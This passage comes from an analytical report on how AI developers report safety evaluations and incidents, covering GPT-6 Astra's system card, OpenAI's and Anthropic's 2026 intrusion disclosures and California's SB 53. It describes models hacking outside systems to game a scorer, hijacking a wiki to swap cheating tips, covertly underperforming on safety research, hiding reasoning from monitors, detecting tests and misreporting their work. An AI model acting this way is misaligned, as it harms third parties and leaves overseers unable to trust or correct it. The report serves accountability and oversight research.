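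In the Cruise case, the injured woman and emergency workers could show that a crash had happened, but the company's video showed exactly how the car had moved. Regulators could use the video only because one agency told another about the dragging, and the second agency had the power to demand the recording and suspend Cruise's permits. A newspaper reader who saw Cruise's first statement had no reason to suspect that it left anything out.

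Outside evidence is much weaker when there is no crash, a problem that also affects reporting laws for general-purpose AI. NHTSA's order doesn't cover a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance or a car that narrowly misses a child, and the agency declined to add near-misses because of the extra work for companies. Firefighters and paramedics can complain about a blocked road, but the only record of a near-miss may be the company's own footage. The senators' letter cites former Tesla workers who labelled such footage and told Reuters they had seen cars almost hit children.

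## AI developers publishing safety tests of their own models

AI developers publish tests of harm that their models might cause, whereas crash reports describe harm that has already happened. The tests measure, for example, how often a new model ignores restrictions or misleads its users. Developers publish the results in a model card or system card, a document released with the model. Google researchers proposed model cards in 2019 as a standard way to describe what a model does well and badly. System cards also cover the safeguards around a model, though developers use the two terms loosely.

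OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model refused dangerous requests, resisted attempts to trick it, got facts wrong and broke rules. OpenAI ran most of the tests itself. The security company Gray Swan, the research organisation Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a few.

Most model cards contain much less. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. All but two had a card and 75% had some safety information, but this was often a general warning, not based on any test, that the model may produce harmful content. Tests by someone other than the developer are rarer. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models that anyone can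 download and found such tests in only eight.

### Choices that change a score

In a first-party evaluation, the developer decides which tests to run, which version of the model to test, how hard to try, when to stop and what to publish. It can change the result through any of these choices without reporting a false number.

Developers train many versions of a model, and the version they test may differ from the one they sell. Forlini (2026) recalls in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Meta denied raising the scores of its Llama 4 model in 2025 by testing an internal version. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

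The tester's effort matters most in tests where a model carries out a long task. The tester gives the model a harness, software that supplies tools and instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a test called ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. The research group Epoch AI reports in a newsletter that changing the harness alone moved scores on a well-known programming test by up to 15%.

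A developer looks better by trying harder on tests of ability but less hard on tests of danger, because a model that fails to plan a cyberattack seems safe. A reader who sees only the score can't tell whether the model was incapable or the testers gave up early.

Developers can also improve a reported score by stopping their tests at a convenient moment. Suppose a model's true score is 77% and luck typically moves each run by two points. A developer who runs the test five times and publishes the best result will report about 79.3% on average. This is selective reporting rather than fabrication, because the published run really happened.

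### Developers' scores on a public science test

Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It chose one model from each of eight developers. One of the eight, Mistral, had not published a score, so Epoch used a figure from an outside tester. These are the other seven:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference |
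|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |

Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch found, and the average difference was 1.1 points. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

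Developers' scores may still tend to be slightly higher than Epoch's. If a developer's score were as likely to be below Epoch's as above it, at least six of the seven would be above it only about 6% of the time. Epoch's significance test was also weak. Its margins of error, two to three points per score, are about what one would expect from chance in the choice of questions. But the developers used the same questions, so that chance variation should largely cancel out when the scores are compared, and the uncertainty about each difference is probably smaller.

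The difference may arise because developers know which settings suit their own models. Even if it were all exaggeration, it would be tiny compared with the gap between surgeons' and neurologists' figures for neck-artery surgery.

This accuracy may not extend to reports of harm, because GPQA Diamond is unusually easy to check. Its questions are public and each has one right answer. Anyone with access to the model can easily repeat the test, so a developer who exaggerates can expect someone to notice, as auditors in Gujarat could when their reports might be backchecked. Tests of harm often use private questions or a version of the model without safeguards, which outsiders can't get. Someone also has to judge whether an answer is harmful. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the most consequential safety claims are the hardest to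 reproduce.

### Newer comparisons

The models in Epoch's comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and newer evidence is less clear. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other party's score to compare it with.

Scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 7.2% of the combinations that more than one party had reported. The share was 52% among 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure. These figures don't show whether the developers' scores were higher, and the threshold doesn't account for chance or different test settings. Differences in settings are hard to rule out because developers seldom disclose them. For 180 combinations that both developers and outsiders had reported,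 the developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders gave 17% of them.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, and the outside foundation that created the test got a similar result, 99.9%. But the foundation also got a score of 63% under standard conditions, and readers needed that figure to compare Astra with other models.

OpenAI's and AISI's results differed more sharply when they tested for misbehaviour. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a very hard hacking task and can cheat by attacking a system it has no permission to touch. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra did this in 0% of cases and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 48%. AISI also gave the models hard hacking tasks, but in a simulation where they could reach the internet and attack other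 people's software. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

Both results can be correct, because the tests tempted the models in different ways. In AISI's tests, the behaviour also fell to two runs in 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. But a reader of the announcement would think that Astra was much better than Sol at staying within limits, whereas AISI's comparison suggests it was much worse. OpenAI's system card includes a frank summary of AISI's tests, which covers the fake identities that Astra created to deceive programmers. The summary's list of key findings omits the comparison with Sol, but the card attributes the list to AISI, so OpenAI may not have decided to leave the comparison out.

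### Harms that developers don't mention

Checking published scores can't reveal tests that a developer never ran or never published. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by third parties.

The researchers scored reports on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject if it contained no evaluation of that subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand it.

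Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. (The quarterly figures for the 186 release reports work out at about 0.56, so the 0.77 seems to include some of what developers published later.)

The gap is weaker evidence about honesty than it seems. The sample included third-party sources because they contained an evaluation, so they could hardly score 0 on the subject they had studied. Developers got a 0 for every subject they skipped. A developer that tests only for bias and privacy, in full detail, averages 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86, across the seven subjects, while an outside paper that tests only for bias, in the same detail, gets a 3. The score also measures detail rather than truth, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge, so a precise but badly wrong figure could earn full marks.

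The trend over time is more informative because it compares developers with developers. The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from at least 2 in the middle of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The score for reporting on bias declined less steadily, from about 1.4 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Each quarter includes only a few models, and the mix of developers changes, but the decline also appears within single companies. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models and only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

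Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers. Some gave innocent reasons for the gaps, such as not having good tests for bias or enough staff to run them. Others said companies chose what to test or report. One said the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and said evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are compulsory.

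Ten anonymous people can't show how common such choices are, but they had little reason to invent what they described. Third parties can fill some of the gaps by testing a model for bias, but they can't find out how much electricity its training used, or how much the people who labelled its data earned, unless the developer tells them.

### Corrections to GPT-6 Astra's launch figures

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and changed several of the published scores within hours. Forlini found the changes by comparing archived copies of the page:

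| Score | First version, 3 September | Later that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, hard mathematics | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hard mathematics | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

The hallucination rate is how often a model states something false. The temporary figures made Astra look better than its rivals on both tests. Most early readers saw those figures, because the page had hardly been accessible before they appeared.

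An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run. The spokesperson also said the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on such tests at Snorkel AI, said late changes are normal because developers are still adjusting the model and the test in the final days.

Error and haste seem more likely explanations than a plan to mislead. OpenAI reversed two of the most flattering changes within about a day, and other changes raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health test. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered undoing that change because the higher score came from a setting that customers can't buy.

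But OpenAI's explanation is hard to check for the hallucination rate, because the system card does not give the number of test items, as Anka Reuel, a lead author of the study of social impacts, and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy pointed out. With 100 items, chance alone could easily move a 4.2% rate by two points, but with 5,000 items a shift that large would almost certainly mean that somebody had changed the test or made a mistake.

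OpenAI was more open about later corrections. The system card has a dated list of changes, including a 22 September correction to Astra's health scores, made because OpenAI had set up the test incorrectly. The entry doesn't give the old scores, so readers need a saved copy of the earlier version to see how far off they were.

### Unfavourable results that OpenAI published

OpenAI has also disclosed results that make its models look bad, sometimes quickly. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. It had concluded this only the night before, and Astra was still four weeks from release. However, warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its abilities.

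Admitting that a model is untrustworthy has no such advantage. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model had become harder to monitor. Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it was less likely than Sol to include anything incriminating. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the card for the models that followed in November, where OpenAI reports that the new models were more likely than Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

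In September 2026, OpenAI's own tests also led it to drop its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and misdescribed what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks. Holding back a more capable product costs money, so this is stronger evidence that OpenAI takes its tests seriously than any statement in a system card. But the public learned the reasons from an interview with the company's head of safety systems in *The Wall Street Journal*, which gives much less detail than a system card.

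The most damaging disclosure came on 4 November, when OpenAI reported that Astra had secretly done worse work on safety research. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account, researchers made two versions of each programming task, changing only names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the other. Sol showed almost no difference.

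The gap fell from six points to five when the researchers left out the cases in which Astra openly refused, and to 0.75 points when they left out every case in which its written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra was overcautious about tasks such as training another model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research, but it could not rule out motives that Astra never wrote down.

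OpenAI staff first noticed the problem on 20 August, two weeks before the release, and the company published its findings 11 weeks after that. It needed some of this time to build the tests and search for a cause, which it did not find. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi praises the company for publishing a result that looks "extremely terrible".

These disclosures show that developers sometimes publish bad results about their own models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many bad results it withheld, so outsiders can't calculate what share it published. The disclosures also come from only one company, at a time when its agents' break-in at Hugging Face had already drawn attention to its safety record.

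### Models that test other models

Developers increasingly use their own models to run these tests. For the Astra card, OpenAI's models wrote some of the prompts meant to trick Astra, and an older OpenAI model read Astra's reasoning for signs that it was gaming the test. Models can examine tens of thousands of conversations, which people could not do in the time available. But if the grading model shares a blind spot with the model it grades, the test will not reveal it.

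There is only weak evidence that models favour themselves or related models when grading. *OPOR-Bench* (2025) had two models grade written reports, including their own. One gave its own reports an extra 0.03 points on average, and the other gave its own 0.02 fewer. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found no meaningful favouritism among models that graded answers about early reading. *SemVerBench* (2026) examined test questions that models had written and found that no model did significantly better on questions from its own family. One scored ten points higher on them, but with only 60 such questions this could be chance. None of these studies asked a model to judge whether a related model had caused harm.

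The choice of grader affects scores more than a grader's bias about its own work. In *OPOR-Bench*, two models graded the same reports and gave averages of 4.02 and 3.62, a gap more than ten times as large as either model's bias. A developer who tries several graders and keeps the most lenient could raise its scores a lot, even if no model favours its own work.

A grader can also miss a larger share of one model's misbehaviour than another's. OpenAI had Astra and Sol continue 54,218 real tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the software tools they used. A monitor looked for misbehaviour, partly by reading the models' reasoning. It flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But OpenAI had also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases and only 40% of Astra's,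 the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and nearly all of the improvement would disappear. Those percentages are invented, and the real ones may be much closer together.

Models can also behave differently when they suspect a test, much as a factory could run its filters only on the day of an audit. In the same simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, and Sol's did in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task where either model's reasoning showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this is reassuring only if models write down their suspicions.

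A developer that relies on a model to build its safety tests could publish a misleading result in good faith if the model covertly underperforms. According to IT之家, Astra sometimes removed items from a safety test, or narrowed an analysis of security flaws, without clearly telling the researchers.

### The case for testing by the developer

Developers have the best access to their own models, and staff who work with a model every day can notice things that a planned test misses. AISI tested Astra for sabotage of safety research and found none, but OpenAI's researchers discovered the covert underperformance because the model kept inventing obstacles in their projects. One project had been stuck for days and moved quickly once a researcher switched to another model.

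Some tests also need equipment that few outsiders have. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company retrained a downloadable model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a criminal could do with it. Outside experts reviewed the methods instead of repeating the work, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response to their review.

OpenAI can also test a model before its own staff start using it, and for as long as it likes. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra so often appeared to detect that it was being tested.

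The main argument against relying on a developer's own safety tests is that the developer makes all the choices that affect the score and profits from a good one. If outside testers have too little time and access, that is partly because the developer decides how much to give them. Their limited time and access is therefore a reason to give them more, and only a weak reason to rely on the developer.

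Third-party testers aren't necessarily independent either. OpenAI's contracts require them to get its written approval before publishing anything about their work. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy, and that no payment depends on the result. But a tester who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Readers often can't judge how serious this conflict of interest is. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports and found that 17, including all seven by outside organisations, gave no information about how the testers were chosen or paid.

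OpenAI and Anthropic tried another arrangement in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They published their results on the same day, Anthropic's in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). A company testing a competitor's models has equipment and expertise that most outsiders lack, and no wish to make those models look good. But it might be lenient if the competitor is about to publish a report on the company's own models. Both companies tested models that were already public, so the results came too late to stop a release.

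## AI developers reporting incidents caused by their models in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. These disclosures concerned real harm rather than test results, and some victims had their own evidence.

### What OpenAI knew before its announcement

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's side comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. It gives this sequence for the intrusion into Hugging Face:

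| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees a model reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a test of hacking ability and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find a serious breach of an internal system and take it offline |
| 7 July | Tests of hacking ability resume |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face is at its height |
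| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert about OpenAI's own systems. Staff see no link with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Staff find evidence that OpenAI's models were involved, and tell Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

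OpenAI told the victim on the same day that it had evidence of its own role, and it told the public a day later. Cruise, by contrast, had video within hours of its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian but left the dragging out of its reports. OpenAI's delay came before it had evidence of its role. Its announcement came 24 days after the alert of 27 June, and the whole intrusion took place in between.

Staff responded to the alerts. After the one on 5 July, they revoked the models' credentials and told the maker of the affected software about a flaw in it. But OpenAI writes that the significance of the models' behaviour was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signs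 could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI's inquiry of 17 July looks strange now because the company was asking its own victim whether it had been harmed. OpenAI was more likely unaware of its models' role than concealing it. If it had suspected them, it would probably have stopped the tests at once, but it stopped them only after the alert of 19 July. However, nobody outside the company has confirmed this part of the account.

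### How the first account changed

In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert came three days after Hugging Face's public notice, and OpenAI's staff confirmed the connection only by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. The announcement credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its own systems, but mentioned none of the earlier alerts, so a reader would have thought that OpenAI's monitoring had worked much better than it had.

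The announcement also named only one victim. A week later, an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that OpenAI's models had also reached a system belonging to one of Modal's customers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI updated its announcement to say that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

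OpenAI called its first findings preliminary and had known of its own role for only a day. Missing some victims is an ordinary mistake at that stage, and waiting for a complete list would have delayed a useful warning. Leaving out the alerts is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's staff had investigated them weeks before. Whoever wrote the announcement may not have known about the alerts, but then the information had still not reached the people who spoke for the company.

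Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the Hugging Face incident at a press event on 23 July. The next day, OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out a month later, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that it left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the models. Hugging Face had published its own, more technical account four weeks before OpenAI's report.

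### The outside inquiry and its terms

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what the models had done. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms:

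- OpenAI defined the period as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models and the test, one of them at OpenAI's request. They excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators could state whether it had removed anything important.
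- The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model.

The investigators reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. One of the noted removals concerned how OpenAI trained and used the main model involved. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

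The inquiry's terms made it almost useless for finding out who at OpenAI knew what. Its data began after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and the period it covered ended before Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI is therefore the only source for its account of those events. The account is more believable where it makes the company look bad, since OpenAI had little reason to invent a warning that its staff had underrated.

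The inquiry is better evidence about the models. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages that the models had sent one another, and estimated that the records they had been given contained slightly over 90% of the models' message board activity. OpenAI had also supplied the messages, so the check was not fully independent, but it would have exposed a crude attempt to hand over only harmless records.

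The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about why the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had written in July that they did so to get the solutions to their test, and it gave much the same explanation in August. Wijk and colleagues found that the models were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators contradicted OpenAI even though it had the power to remove information, but this finding did the company little harm.

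The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the intrusion. The investigators caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the models it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

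OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests for incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July and stopped all tests of hacking ability that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It examined 141,006 test runs in all. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

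In August, while collecting transcripts for an inquiry by METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth intrusion, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those. In September, Anthropic reported that the wider search had found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

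That is reassuring, but less so than the figure of 481 million suggests. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still catch all four known ones about one time in 16, and the known incidents may be easier to find than any that remain. The search also relied on Claude to find misbehaviour by other versions of Claude. When Anthropic tested a separate monitor on the incident that worried the company most, the monitor missed it because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the target was simulated.

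Anthropic also corrected its first account. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. The test instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, and Anthropic wrote that Claude had therefore believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September the company withdrew this explanation because it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Further analysis suggested that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real.

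In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped an attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been chance.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's first accounts each made the company look better than the later evidence did. If haste were the only cause, some mistakes would probably have made the companies look worse. With only two companies, this pattern could be a coincidence, but sincere bias would also produce it. Anthropic published both corrections itself, which counts in its favour.

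Anthropic's agreement with METR is also much broader than OpenAI's was. METR has eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, but it covered a separate subject, how the company uses AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

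### An incident that OpenAI did not announce

Hugging Face had disclosed that it was broken into before OpenAI knew of its own role, so OpenAI could not have kept the break-in secret. A case that emerged in September is a better test of voluntary disclosure. Starting in May, OpenAI's models had taken over a German wiki and used it to exchange messages, including tips for cheating on tasks. Outside researchers found more than 15,000 of the models' edits in late August and took their findings to Reuters.

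*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, cites two people who said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. Four people said legal advisers and others had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It also said the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in that report.

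NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that the company later gave another reason for its silence, saying that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. This is similar to a hospital deciding that a known complication isn't harm. The company's explanation may be sincere, but the people who made the decision worked for the company that stood to be embarrassed.

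OpenAI changed its position the day after the story came out. It conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six other cases of misbehaviour, the oldest from October 2025.

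Under OpenAI's new disclosure framework, any employee can flag a case and ask the company to publish it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The framework should help when staff see a problem and don't know whom to tell. But it is voluntary, and OpenAI's technical staff still decide which cases to publish.

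### Where reporting failed

| Case | Step that failed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before the Hugging Face intrusion | Judging and passing on | Staff saw the alerts but let testing continue, and leaders did not grasp what the models were doing |
| OpenAI, the German wiki | Judging or passing on | Officials reportedly knew but did not tell the public |
| Anthropic, all four incidents | Noticing | The transcripts existed, but nobody had found the intrusions in them |
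| Both companies' first accounts | Accuracy | Each account was too favourable to the company |

These failures need different remedies. Anthropic had concentrated its monitoring elsewhere and did not cover its tests, especially those that other organisations ran for it. It generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from those tests afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). More monitoring would address that directly. It would have helped OpenAI less in June, when the monitoring tool worked but the people who received the alert decided to let the test continue.

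Nobody can calculate what share of its incidents either company has reported, because no independent count exists. The developers hold the transcripts, and victims may not know that anything has happened, as was the case with the two organisations that Anthropic reached. OpenAI warned that its six reports were neither a complete list nor a guide to how often its models misbehave.

Outsiders have started their own lists of incidents. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens across all the major AI companies. Comparing such a list with the companies' disclosures would not give a reliable capture-recapture estimate of the total number of incidents, because the standard method assumes the two lists are independent, and OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had published them.

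There is no agreed unit for counting incidents. Anthropic's four incidents comprise seven test runs, in four of which the model attacked the same target. The Hugging Face intrusion counts as one incident, though roughly 700 copies of OpenAI's models took part. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and to open the most serious to deeper investigation. A company's own log would not be an independent measure, but an auditor could check it.

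### Why California's law did not apply

Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
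- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

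*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said OpenAI's intrusion did not meet the threshold. This is easy to understand for the first three kinds of incident, because no injuries were reported and the damage was far from catastrophic. The fourth is more arguable, because OpenAI's models did try to falsify records of their actions in a test that was not designed to provoke deception. But Wijk and colleagues found that the models were trying to fool an automatic scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. For the fourth kind to apply, the state would also have had to conclude that the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

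Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. The bill might have covered the intrusion, though lawyers could have argued about whether the intrusion demonstrably increased that risk. A simpler amendment to SB 53 would require developers to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems, even if nobody is hurt. Similarly, under NHTSA's crash order, an airbag going off is enough to require a report.

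A broader definition would still not settle when a company has discovered an incident. If OpenAI discovered its problem on 20 July, it had until 4 August to report and reported two weeks early. If the alert of 27 June counted as discovery, the deadline would have passed on 12 July, while the intrusion was still going on.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the reporting rules may therefore not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach. OpenAI first called this a "pre-release" model, then wrote a week later that it had never intended to release it. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the models involved, but regulators have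 a stronger basis for acting on it because it is a public product.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

### Penalties after disclosure

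Legal trouble after a disclosure could discourage other companies from disclosing incidents. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August. OpenAI's account of the June alert is useful to anyone trying to prove that the attack was foreseeable, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to publish less. The greater danger is that companies will stop looking for incidents. Anthropic had intrusions to disclose only because it searched for ones the victims had not noticed. These concerns are reasonable, since protection from punishment seems to have increased reporting in Danish aviation.

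But the events of 2026 are poor evidence that companies will disclose enough if left alone. Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI probably couldn't have kept that incident secret. OpenAI reportedly chose not to disclose the wiki incident, which it could keep secret. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot all disclosed incidents months after they happened. Anthropic's delay reflects late discovery more than reluctance, since it went public within a week of finding the first three incidents.

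There is little evidence so far that legal pressure has stopped developers from disclosing incidents. OpenAI published its six further cases after the Alabama subpoena, though none was as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion. The California lawsuit is too recent to have had a visible effect.

A law could punish companies for failing to report incidents while barring the state from using a report against a company that filed it promptly. This protection would be hard to design because developers hold nearly all the evidence. If it covered only the report, investigators could demand the underlying transcripts and build the same case from them, so companies would gain little by reporting. If it also covered the transcripts, a company with reckless safeguards could escape punishment by reporting on time. As a compromise, the law could protect the transcripts only if the company gives independent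 investigators full access to them and lets them choose which period and questions to investigate.

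## When a finding about self-reports holds in another setting

A lawmaker who wants honest reports from AI developers could copy the legal protection that pilots have or the audit reform in Gujarat. Either choice involves transfer, which means applying a finding from one setting to another. AI developers differ from pilots and textile factories in many ways, but only some of those differences affect whether the findings hold for them.

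### The transfer formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when a result from one population applies to another. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, but suppose people of the same age respond alike in both cities. The effect in New York is then the average of the Los Angeles effects, weighted by the ages of New Yorkers:

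P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

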